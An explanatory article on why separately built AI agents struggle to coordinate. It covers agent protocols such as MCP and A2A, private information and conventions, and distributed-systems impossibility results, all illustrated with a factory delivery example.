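# Technical obstacles to coordination among AI agents: data sharing, privacy and agreement on joint behaviour

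## What separately built agents must settle before they can act together

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf. Most agents today combine a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) with tools, a memory and a set of instructions. Unlike a chatbot that answers one question at a time, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides this loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as sending an order or editing a file, and turns the results back into text. Words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe how such a system behaves and do not imply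 that it understands anything as a person does.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as the traveller whose agent books a flight or the shop whose agent answers customers. When two agents with different principals share a task, it is no longer enough for each to do right by its own principal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), whose research agenda underlies much of the present work, distinguishes "vertical" coordination between a machine and the human it should obey from "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. Horizontal coordination involves bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents can each serve their own principal faithfully and still end in conflict if the principals' interests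 diverge.

### A team from one developer, and two strangers

Many groups of agents in use today come from a single developer. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one example, an experimental feature of the company's coding tool. One session leads the team, creating tasks and assigning them. The teammates are copies of the same software and by default run on the lead's model. Each has its own working context, but they all share a task list, a messaging system and a file that lists the team's members. If two teammates try to claim the same task, a file lock ensures that only one gets it. No teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are finished.

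Agents that share a model can still fail to coordinate. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to a platform with a shared map of theorem statements, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. The researchers could make that change because they controlled all the agents.

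Separately built agents have no common owner. The term covers agents that different developers made, or that run for different principals, and that share no memory, training or instructions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this separation in the laboratory by giving each agent a sealed computing environment with its own documents, tools and passwords. The agents cannot open one another's files and can interact only through messages. Outside the laboratory, the degree of separation varies. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that have accepted a common set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no authority over both. An organisation can inspect and rewrite every agent in the first case, but only its own in the other two.

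For a while, developers could avoid the problem by designing, training and testing their agents and tools together. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* predicted in 2025 that this approach would become less workable over time, because agents from different companies would increasingly encounter each other and have to finish tasks jointly.

### A delivery to arrange

Suppose a factory needs a pallet of machine parts. The factory and its supplier each leave the arrangements to an agent, and the two agents come from different developers. Each agent has a calendar, a price limit and a fact that its company would rather keep private.

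| | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The factory can receive goods on Tuesday, Thursday or Friday | A lorry is free on Monday, Tuesday or Thursday |
| Price limit | Pay at most €1,000 | Accept no less than €800 |
| Confidential fact | The factory runs out of the part on Saturday | A large customer has cancelled and the warehouse is full |

Anyone who could read both columns would see within a minute that Tuesday and Thursday both work, as does any price from €800 to €1,000. But each agent can read only one column, and the two must settle five things before a lorry arrives at an open gate.

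Separately built agents must settle what their messages mean. Suppose the supplier's agent offers "Thursday, €900" and the buyer's agent accepts. In the supplier's system, Thursday is the day the lorry leaves the depot, but in the buyer's system it is the day the goods arrive. The €900 may or may not include unloading. Both agents have recorded an agreement, but their records describe different deliveries. Grounding is the exchange by which two parties make sure they mean the same thing by the same words. Hammond and colleagues note that it becomes harder when the agents interact with the world through different tools, as these two do.

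**Which facts to reveal.** The agents cannot find a common day if neither discloses anything about its calendar. But if the supplier's agent shares its full calendar, the factory's agent can see how many lorries stand idle, and perhaps which days the supplier keeps for the factory's competitors. The Saturday deadline is harder to decide about. If the supplier's agent knew of it, it could give the order priority, but it could also hold out for €1,000, since the factory has little time to look elsewhere. Knowing that the supplier's warehouse is full would give the buyer's agent similar leverage. In some trades, the agent has no choice about what to withhold. Shekkizhar and colleagues mention outside lawyers, who cannot pass privileged documents to another firm, and payment agents, which cannot give a card issuer's credentials to a merchant.

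Two agents may fail to reach a deal if neither knows what the other will do. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a mismatch between two licensing agents that could also arise between a supplier's agent and a buyer's. Suppose the supplier's agent opens at €1,050 and offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two. The talks end with no delivery, even though the buyer's limit was €200 above the supplier's. Either rule might work well with a different partner. To avoid the breakdown, at least one agent would have had to predict the other's next move or ask about it.

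**Agents must settle which of several workable plans to follow.** Suppose the agents have exchanged their free days, and Tuesday and Thursday are equally good, but the connection drops before they choose one. If the buyer's agent reserves the loading bay for Tuesday and the supplier's agent sends the lorry on Thursday, the delivery fails, even though either day would have worked.

Before two agents act together, each needs to know whether the other will keep to their agreement. Suppose a factory's agent and a supplier's agent agree on a Thursday delivery, and on Wednesday another customer offers the supplier more for the same lorry. The agreement is worth little to the factory if the supplier's agent drops it whenever something better comes along. A buyer's agent that expects this may order a second pallet elsewhere as insurance, so the factory pays twice. Dafoe and colleagues give the example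 of a driver who will open a gap for another only if the second driver commits to moving on through the lane and not staying in it. A supplier's agent may also agree to terms that the supplier never authorised it to accept.

### Some terms

Private information means facts one agent has that its partner cannot observe, including data, goals and limits. Examples are the factory's €1,000 ceiling and any instruction to put speed ahead of price.

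A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting, each of which works only if everyone follows it. Driving on the left is a convention, and so is using a particular language. *ConventionPlay* (2026) illustrates this with English and French, since either works for two agents that both use it. In the delivery example, "take the earliest day that suits both" would be a convention, and "take the latest" would be an equally good one.

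In pure coordination, everyone ranks the possible outcomes in the same order, and the only difficulty is making matching choices. The choice between Tuesday and Thursday is pure coordination as long as neither firm cares which day it gets. Hammond and colleagues caution that two agents with similar-sounding goals do not necessarily qualify, because two contestants who both want the same prize are rivals. Similarly, the factory and the supplier both want to be €100 better off, which makes them opponents when they negotiate the price.

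In mixed-motive coordination, all the agents prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which is best, as the factory and the supplier do about the price. At €820 the factory pays €180 less than its limit and the supplier gets €20 more than its own. At €980 the factory saves €20 and the supplier gains €180. Both prefer either price to no sale, which gives them nothing. Situations with no common interest are unusual. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest strategic games, those with two players and two choices each. It yields 144 distinct games once each player's payoffs are reduced to a ranking, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Real tasks also mix the types, as this one does with its day and its price, so an agent may have to be accommodating on one point and bargain carefully on another in the same conversation.

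In self-play, researchers test an agent with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained beside. In cross-play, they test it with an independently made partner. If developer A's agents always take the earliest common day, Tuesday, and developer B's always take the latest, Thursday, each developer's buyer and supplier always agree, so both developers see perfect scores in self-play. But when A's buyer deals with B's supplier, or B's buyer with A's supplier, every delivery fails. The cross-play score, which researchers average over both ways of assigning the roles, is therefore zero.

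Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, explain that such a gap arises in agents that learn by trial and error because agents that train together tend to settle on arbitrary conventions, which work inside the group and fail with outsiders. The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score measures how much the agents depend on these conventions. The line between self-play and cross-play is less clear for language models, because most of them never trained on the task. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, count two copies of one model with the same prompt as self-play, because a provider may well tune its model to work with itself.

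### Where such agents already meet

Programming is probably the most familiar setting. Hayler and colleagues point to Cursor, a coding tool in which agents running on different companies' models write code together. These agents usually share a principal and a set of files, and only the makers of the models differ. *MPAC* (2026) considers a harder case, in which two people's agents can edit the same code repository and nobody has the authority to direct both. One agent may overwrite the other's work. Worse, the two sets of changes may merge with no reported conflict into a program whose parts rest on inconsistent assumptions.

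PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes a small market inside Anthropic that comes close to the delivery example. Each of 69 employees received an agent briefed on what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and no human intervened in the bargaining. However, all the agents ran on versions of Claude, so they represented different people but came from the same developer. Trade between fully separate agents is still new. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. They found few systems that deliberately connected agents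 to each other, though consumers' own agents had begun to use companies' customer services.

Self-driving cars run the same general kind of loop, with or without a language model, and supply the most visible cases. Three driverless taxis from three companies blocked one another in Austin, Texas, although none of the companies had anything to gain from a blocked street. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* dates the incident to 25 October 2026. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a video of it, on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. A Tesla Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car, and a Waymo had taken the middle of the road when a Zoox came the other way. The Zoox backed up until another parked car stopped it. The Waymo kept creeping after it, although by then there was room to pass.

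Separately built agents are rarely tested together before they interact. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed in 2025 that no framework required or even enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents behave with those of other laboratories.

### Six views of the main obstacle

People who work on these failures disagree about which obstacle matters most. Some think agents mainly lack common communication protocols, which are published standards for the form and order of messages. The best known are A2A, for messages between agents, and MCP, for an agent's access to tools. Others doubt that better messages can be enough. If a channel may lose messages, no number of confirmations gives two agents common knowledge of a plan, meaning that each knows the plan, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A third view is that today's models work well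 alone but are bad at dividing work, keeping a partner informed and checking what the partner reports. Researchers who study first meetings between unfamiliar agents emphasize missing conventions, and want developers to agree on general principles of coordination before their agents meet. Those who start from bargaining theory think the main problem is that principals want different things, so even skilled agents with a perfect channel may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both sides. A sixth view is that confidentiality is the decisive limit, because the agents could find a good plan by pooling what they know, but their principals cannot safely let them.

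## The case for common communication protocols

The organisations that publish standards for agents say separately built agents fail to work together because somebody must first connect each pair, and doing that by hand takes too much work. According to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), a post by the project behind the A2A standard, developers used to write new integration code for every pairing of agents from different frameworks. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts A2A and other open-source projects, calls coordination "the bottleneck" in autonomous software and credits A2A with removing it.

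Without a common protocol, each pair of agents may need its own interface. N agents form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If every agent implements one shared standard, ten agents need ten implementations and a hundred need a hundred. The factory in the delivery example would build one interface, and so would each of its potential suppliers.

N(N−1)/2 is the upper limit on the number of custom integrations among N agents, because most agents have no need to communicate with most others. A common protocol can still save a lot of work when each agent has few partners. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports an estimate by Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, that custom integrations with the platforms that sell publishers' advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work, against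 50 on a shared standard. This is one executive's estimate for one industry, and it covers only the work of connecting. The claim that missing protocols are the *main* obstacle also depends on whether agents finish their shared task once they are connected.

### Message languages of the 1990s

Researchers tried to give agents a common language long before large language models existed. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of an American research programme in the early 1990s. Later in the decade, an industry body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published a rival, FIPA ACL. Both languages separate the content of a message from what the sender is doing by sending it, which is marked by a label called a performative. For example, "a lorry on Thursday" is news when labelled "inform" but a request for transport when labelled "request".

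FIPA gave each performative a formal definition in terms of beliefs and intentions. When a sender s informs a receiver r of a statement p, the definition has two parts:

- Precondition: Bₛ p ∧ ¬Bₛ(Bifᵣ p ∨ Uifᵣ p)
- Intended effect: Bᵣ p

Bₛ p means that the sender believes p. Bifᵣ p means that the receiver believes either that p is true or that p is false, and Uifᵣ p means that it leans one way without being sure. So an agent may inform another of p only if it believes p and does not think the other already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver believes p. To "request" an action, the sender must believe that the receiver can perform it and must not believe that the receiver already intends to. The intended effect is that the receiver performs the action. With definitions like these, an agent could plan its messages as it plans other actions, by working back from the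 effect it wants.

In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. If the supplier's agent tells the buyer's agent that a lorry is free on Thursday when its schedule has none, it has broken FIPA's rule, but the buyer's agent receives the same message an honest supplier would have sent. A laboratory certifying products for the standard could not check this either, unless it could inspect each agent and find something inside that counts as a belief. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason critics consider these languages outdated for agents from different sources.

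Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Under this definition, an agent that tells another that a lorry is available commits itself to the truth of that statement, and a supplier's agent that accepts an order commits itself to delivering it. Anyone who has the message log and can see whether the delivery arrived can tell whether the supplier's agent kept its commitment.

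The FIPA standards never spread across the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2025) attributes this mainly to the agents, which lacked the general reasoning needed to build applications that would have made a complicated standard worth adopting. The Semantic Web, a later plan to label web data so that machines could interpret it, failed because labelling was burdensome and large shared vocabularies were difficult to agree on. This history suggests that a standard is not enough by itself. Supporters of today's protocols can answer that capable agents now exist and lack only a common way to connect. A standard can also specify much less than before, because a language model can interpret ordinary sentences that a 1990s agent could not.

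### One protocol for tools, another for partners

Two standards dominate. Anthropic released the first, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in late 2024. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a documented way for the software around an agent's model to find out which operations an outside system offers, call one of them and receive a structured answer. The outside system runs an MCP server, which can offer data to read, functions to execute and reusable templates for prompting the model. The buyer's agent might use one MCP server to read the factory's calendar and another to check its stock.

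Google announced the second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. It covers communication between the buyer's agent and the supplier's. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* argues that ordinary web interfaces are too rigid for this because they suit fixed calls with predictable answers, while a partner agent may need to ask a question or work for hours before it has a result. The standards projects call MCP the vertical connection between an agent and its tools, and A2A the horizontal connection between agents.

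In practice, developers also use MCP to connect agents, by wrapping a whole agent as an MCP tool. To test this, Predoaia and colleagues built the same system once on MCP and once on A2A. A coordinating agent passed a written description to a second agent, which produced a software model from it. A third agent checked the model's syntax and a fourth checked the model against the description. Any fault led to another attempt, up to a fixed limit. Both protocols could support the work. The MCP version was lighter, but the team had to write its own code to keep track of the conversation and each job's progress. A2A has both functions built in, but its implementation was substantially more complex. Because the same researchers wrote all four agents and fixed the order of work in advance, the comparison helps developers estimate how much code to expect but provides little evidence about how agents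 from different companies would interact for the first time.

### The delivery over A2A

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) breaks an exchange into five steps, and the factory's pallet of machine parts can illustrate all of them. The buyer's agent is the client, which requests a task, and the supplier's agent is the remote agent, which carries it out.

First the buyer's agent downloads the supplier's agent card, a structured file that by default sits at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain. The buyer's agent must already know the domain or find the card in a private registry, because the specification defines no standard interface for registries. It then reads the card, which lists the name and provider of the supplier's agent, the addresses where that agent receives messages, the protocol versions it supports, the login methods it accepts and the skills it offers. One skill might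 be "arrange a delivery", listed with a few sample requests.

The buyer's agent then authenticates itself, for instance with an access key, and sends a message. A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. Here, one part might be text requesting one pallet on Tuesday, Thursday or Friday, and another might be a file containing the part list.

If the supplier's agent could answer at once, it would send a message. Checking lorries takes time, so it creates a task, a piece of work with its own identifier that both sides can follow. The task starts in the state SUBMITTED and moves to WORKING. The supplier's agent finds that a lorry is free on two of the three days, sets the task to INPUT_REQUIRED, and asks which day the factory prefers and whether €900 is acceptable. The task pauses until the buyer's agent answers "Thursday, yes". If the supplier needed a further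 credential, such as access to the factory's account, its agent would pause the task with AUTH_REQUIRED. Every task ends as COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED, and after that it accepts no more messages.

In the last step, the supplier's agent returns the result as an artifact, which here might be a PDF delivery confirmation. The buyer's agent can wait for it, check at intervals, keep a connection open for updates or provide an address where the supplier's system can notify it. Before version 1.0, a client that lost a task's identifier also lost the work. Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*.

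An agent may need separate standards for retrieving data, consulting other agents and placing orders. *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols* (Saboo and Overholt, 2026) demonstrates several companies' protocols by building an agent that manages supplies for a restaurant. The agent uses MCP to query the stock database and A2A to ask a remote agent for today's wholesale price of salmon. Because each supplier has its own checkout system, the agent also needs the Universal Commerce Protocol to order from all of them in the same way, as @IT's *MCP、A2A、UCP、AP2……乱立するAIプロトコル、どこでどう使うべき？* notes in discussing the example.

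### Hidden internals and signed cards

Throughout this exchange, the buyer's agent sees only the messages, task states and artifacts that the supplier's agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. One reason for this opacity is commercial, since a supplier is unlikely to join a network that exposes its pricing rules to customers. The other is to avoid the trouble with FIPA. A standard that makes no assumptions about an agent's internal workings can connect agents of any design, and anyone can check whether a message follows it. A2A's task states come fairly close to what Singh wanted, because both parties can see them.

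Opacity prevents the buyer's agent from checking whether a task marked WORKING is really under way, or whether €900 is a standard price or one invented for a customer in a hurry. Opacity is also not enough to protect secrets, because an agent can still write its principal's price limit into a message. This danger belongs with the case about confidential data.

Signed agent cards address the narrower risk of impersonation. The Linux Foundation lists them among the features of version 1.0, but AI Central's industry newsletter issue *Protocols in Production* dates card signing to version 0.3 in July 2025. The provider computes a signature from the card's contents and a private key, and the client checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. The buyer's agent can conclude that the card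 comes from the supplier only if it also has reason to believe that the key is the supplier's.

A valid signature does not prove that the listed skills work, that the supplier's agent will honour its commitments, or that the supplier has authorised the agent to sell at €820. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, considers identity and delegation the least settled part of the field. The most downloaded identity scheme, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, establishes which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what that principal has allowed. Edwards heads the identity company cheqd and so has an interest in the gap, but others describe it too. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), the security chief Kevin Paige compares MCP and A2A to dial tones that come with no rule about who may place the call. When an A2A task stops at AUTH_REQUIRED, the client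 has to obtain the credential outside the protocol.

### How widely companies use them

The Linux Foundation counted more than 50 organisations supporting A2A in April 2025 and more than 150 a year later, among them Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) into A2A in August 2025. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also looks after MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members that October.

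Support for a protocol can mean anything from daily use to a name on a partner list. In November 2026, Edwards compared software downloads, code contributions and developers' bookmarks across the competing specifications and found that the heavily announced ones were often not the most widely used. Counting published agent cards is a more direct check. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the API directory APIs.io, lists 421 companies that serve a file at A2A's standard address. Only 258 of the files conform to version 1.0.0, so a client that follows the specification strictly may be unable to use the other 163.

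An easily quoted figure from November 2026 is lower still. An image caption in Rijo's explainer on A2A reads "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption doesn't name the firms or define "use", which might mean offering A2A to customers or running one's own agents on it, and those would give quite different counts. Even if the 22 firms were a random sample, five users would be compatible with a true share between about 8% and 45%. The figure is consistent with other signs that use lags behind support, but it is weak evidence by itself.

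MCP is far ahead of other protocols. AI Central reported 97 million monthly downloads of its Python and TypeScript libraries by February 2026, and veda.ng counted 198 million from the JavaScript registry npm alone in the 30 days to 9 August. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so these figures do not measure the number of users. A count of what people have built also suggests that MCP is ahead. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* examined 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for business agents, and AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* found that MCP was the only thing all three had in common.

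The standard for connecting an agent to its own tools has spread much further than A2A, the standard for communicating with outside agents. Supporters of A2A can fairly say that it is newer and that few companies yet have agents with other agents to communicate with. Still, if missing protocols were the main obstacle to that communication, one would expect A2A to have spread faster in its 18 months as a free standard backed by the largest cloud companies.

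### What the protocols leave undefined

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, June 2026) asks whether agents could use the existing protocols to make a decision as a group. It draws on organisational theory, earlier research on agents, and rules for businesses to derive six functions that such a group needs. It then checks each protocol's specification for these functions, counting only what the text itself defines. The results for the three best-known protocols were as follows.

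| Function | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing participants, assigning roles | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberation: arguments, challenges and replies in an orderly form | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting: combining preferences under set rules | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent: keeping minority views in the final record | Absent | Absent | Absent |
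| Escalation: rules for handing a decision to a human | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit: a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent |

A2A gets partial credit for membership because agents can list their cards in a directory, though listing a card does not admit an agent to a group. ACP gets partial credit for deliberation because Kang and Diponegoro find that it has messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering, but these support negotiation between two parties, not within a larger group. In their example, a company wants five agents to decide whether a system design meets its compliance rules. The agents would need to admit a security reviewer in the role of sceptic, challenge a claim for lack of evidence and cast blind votes. A2A can carry all of this in messages, but the standard does not specify how the receiving agent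 can identify a message as a vote, who may vote or how many votes decide the question.

The analysis scores strictly, marking escalation as absent from A2A because no rule specifies when it must happen, even though A2A's two waiting states let an agent stop and bring in a human. The ACP column also describes a design that IBM had folded into A2A ten months earlier. Many joint tasks need no vote, and two agents arranging a delivery face more serious gaps. None of A2A's eight task states records that the supplier is now bound to deliver on Thursday, or what it owes if it does not. COMPLETED might mean that the supplier's agent has booked the lorry or that the pallet has arrived, depending on what each side took the task to be. Some researchers want to close the first gap, the missing record of obligations, with commitments that software can enforce, which is also relevant to whether one agent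 can know what another intends.

### Standards and other people's agents

Davidson and colleagues, who tested pairs of models on shared mazes in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), doubt that protocols can solve the problem even in principle. No protocol fixed in advance covers every situation, and nobody can impose one on other people's agents.

Online retail in 2026 supports the second point. AI Central's *The Alexa Exception* counts four competing standards for shopping agents in under five months. Walmart built a gateway on MCP that admits approved agents from several companies. Amazon blocked Meta's agent in September and later extended the restrictions to those of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, while its own Alexa kept buying from other retailers' sites. A better specification would not remove Amazon's commercial reasons for keeping competitors' agents out. The developers of standards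 show little sign of restraint either. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists at least eight standards for agents, including three unrelated ones with the initials ACP, and quotes the analyst David Mooter calling the situation a "land grab".

The standards projects have three replies to the first point. One is that protocols can be extended. A2A lets developers define extensions with new data fields, operations and task states, and Kang and Diponegoro accept that all six functions they found missing could in theory be added this way, although nobody had yet proposed such an extension. But an extension helps only when both agents have it. Agents that share a base protocol may also follow different rules built on top of it. The advertising industry, for example, has two rival sets of rules for agents that buy and sell ads, both of which provide for communication over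 MCP and A2A. PPC Land reported in August 2026 that the two overlap on 13 functions, including pricing, negotiation and the creation of orders. According to Schlosser, neither runs at scale.

Another reply is version negotiation, in which a client states which version of A2A it uses, and a server that does not support that version returns an error instead of misreading the message. Version 1.0 renamed the task states and changed how messages label their parts, so software written for version 0.3 cannot read the new messages without help. The official libraries include a compatibility mode, but the JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. Negotiation therefore works as long as both sides maintain support for at least one common version.

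The third reply is the most persuasive. Because an A2A message can contain ordinary text, two agents can discuss a problem that no designer foresaw. If the lorry needs a ramp and the factory has none, the supplier's agent can write that, even though the standard has no field for ramps. According to Petrova and colleagues, the main difference from earlier generations is that the model now determines what a message means, which used to depend first on the platform and later on labelled data.

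But that reply also weakens the claim that protocols are the main obstacle, because it leaves the hardest part of coordination to the agents. The April 2026 announcement includes two conflicting descriptions of A2A. The Linux Foundation says it provides a "common semantic model", while Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer who has worked on agent standards since 2024, calls it a "syntactic layer" on which others have yet to build richer meaning. The delivery example supports Muscariello's description. "Thursday, €900" is a valid A2A message even when the two firms' systems mean different things by Thursday. The agents will discover the difference only if one of them asks, and in the maze experiments, models often failed even though they could write anything to each other.

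## The case that messages cannot guarantee joint action

AI agents can discuss almost anything in ordinary language. Some researchers in distributed systems, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages, still think it is a mistake to expect agents to settle their differences by talking, and to do so better as models improve. Their field has proved limits on what any group of communicating machines can guarantee, and these limits apply however intelligent the machines are.

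A 2026 blog post by kirancodes, *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, applies these limits to teams of coding agents. Kirancodes, who works on proving software correct, was answering colleagues whose advice was to "just wait a few months" for better models. A prompt P such as "an app to track recipes" is vague, so many different programs would satisfy it, and the post calls the set of these programs Φ(P). If several agents each build one component, the components fit together only if they all belong to a single program φ in Φ(P). For example, when the agent writing the network code picks a library, the agent that assembles the app must organise everything else around that choice. The agents therefore have to agree on one φ while they work, which distributed-systems researchers call a consensus problem.

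A supervisor could merge changes one at a time, but kirancodes argues that this is only one way of handling the conflict and that work built on a rejected design is still lost. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless provides some evidence that supervisors can help. It tested teams of up to five copies of one model on twenty programming subtasks. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose for themselves, the median fell to 0.88 times, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents overwrote each other's files and started functions before the code they depended on existed. Fixed assignments did make teams more vulnerable to delays from a slow member. Separately built agents, however, usually have no supervisor that they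 all must obey, so they need some other way to agree.

### Why no number of confirmations is enough

The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978, was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals camp on separate hills. They win if both attack and lose if only one does, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

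The delivery works the same way if the supplier's agent will send the lorry on Thursday only when it is sure of a loading bay, and the buyer's agent will pay for the bay only when it is sure the lorry will come. The supplier's agent writes "Thursday" but cannot tell whether the message arrived, so it waits for a confirmation. The buyer's agent confirms but cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, and the lorry will not come unless it did. So the buyer's agent needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on.

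Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that no cleverer exchange avoids the difficulty. They assume that neither agent acts if no message arrives, and that any message may vanish. The proof works back from the last message:

1. Suppose some procedure guarantees that the agents never act alone, and that in some runs both act. Among those runs, pick one with the fewest delivered messages.
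2. That number is not zero, because without messages neither agent acts.
3. Now let the last delivered message vanish, along with any later ones. Its sender sees exactly what it saw before, so it still acts.
4. Since the procedure never lets one agent act alone, the receiver must act too, although the message never came.
5. Both agents have now acted with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice in step 1. So no such procedure exists.

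A more intelligent sender would do no better, because the two runs look identical to it.

The result is closely connected to common knowledge. Eφ means "everyone knows φ", E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact φ is common knowledge, written Cφ, when Eᵏφ holds for every k. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so a finite exchange always stops at some k, but acting together requires every level. If a procedure never lets one agent act alone, an agent that acts can infer that its partner is acting too. So whenever both act, both know that both are acting, and repeating the inference gives every further level. Halpern and Moses prove that, when messages may be lost, a fact can be common knowledge after an exchange only if it would have been common knowledge with no messages delivered.

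Reliable delivery alone does not solve the problem. If a message arrives either at once or after ε seconds, and nobody can tell which, each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another ε seconds, so the agents never reach common knowledge. A shared clock would solve this, because each message could carry the time it was sent. If messages always arrive within ε seconds, the contents of a message then become common knowledge ε seconds after it was sent.

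### Accepting a small risk

Companies arrange deliveries every day without common knowledge, perhaps because they don't need an absolute guarantee. Suppose each message independently has a 1% chance of getting lost. The supplier's agent sends "the lorry is coming on Thursday" three times and then dispatches it, and the buyer's agent books the bay if any copy arrives. The plan fails only if all three copies are lost, which happens on average once in a million deliveries.

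Losses are often not independent, since one outage can lose all three copies. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, calculate the risk when an adversary chooses which messages are lost but cannot see the agents' random numbers. If the agents have R rounds of messages, their chance of disagreeing is at least 1/R, and an older algorithm by Varghese and Lynch achieves exactly 1/R. One agent draws a secret random number k between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. Each agent tracks how many levels of "I know that you know" it has reached, and acts only if it has received k and its level is at least k. The agents' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only when their levels differ and k equals the higher one.

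No algorithm can do better. An agent's probability of acting must be 0 when no messages arrive, and 1 when everyone wants to act and every message arrives. R steps connect these two cases, and each step can change that probability by no more than the permitted chance of disagreement, so the permitted chance must be at least 1/R. Even with a hundred rounds of messages, the worst pattern of losses leaves a 1% risk of disagreement, whereas three copies were enough when losses were random.

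A shared server is another way around this problem. Halpern and Moses note that when machines share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, a fact that one of them knows is automatically common knowledge. If both companies used one booking site, a booking there could settle the day for both. But they would first have to agree on the site, and each agent would still have to reach it over a network that can fail.

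### When silence might mean a crash

The coordinated-attack proof relies on lost messages. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved a limit that holds even when every message arrives. Two or more processes (running programs) each start with a 0 or a 1, which could stand for Tuesday and Thursday, and must settle on one value. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

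- Messages arrive intact and exactly once, but there is no limit on how long they take, and they may arrive out of order.
- Processes can run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks.
- At most one process may stop without warning, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow.
- Each process is deterministic, so its state and the message it receives fully determine what it does next.

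A procedure is acceptable if no two processes ever decide differently, both values are possible outcomes, and every permitted run ends in a decision by at least one process. The theorem is that no procedure is acceptable, because any procedure that meets the first two conditions has a permitted run in which no process ever decides.

The proof follows groups that are still undecided, meaning that either value could still win. At least one starting position must be undecided. If every starting position were bound to end in 0 or in 1, one could line them up so that neighbours differ in only one process's value, and somewhere a position bound to end in 0 would sit next to one bound to end in 1. If the process in which those two differ stopped before doing anything, the others could not tell the positions apart and would have to reach the same decision in both, which contradicts the assumption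 that the two end differently.

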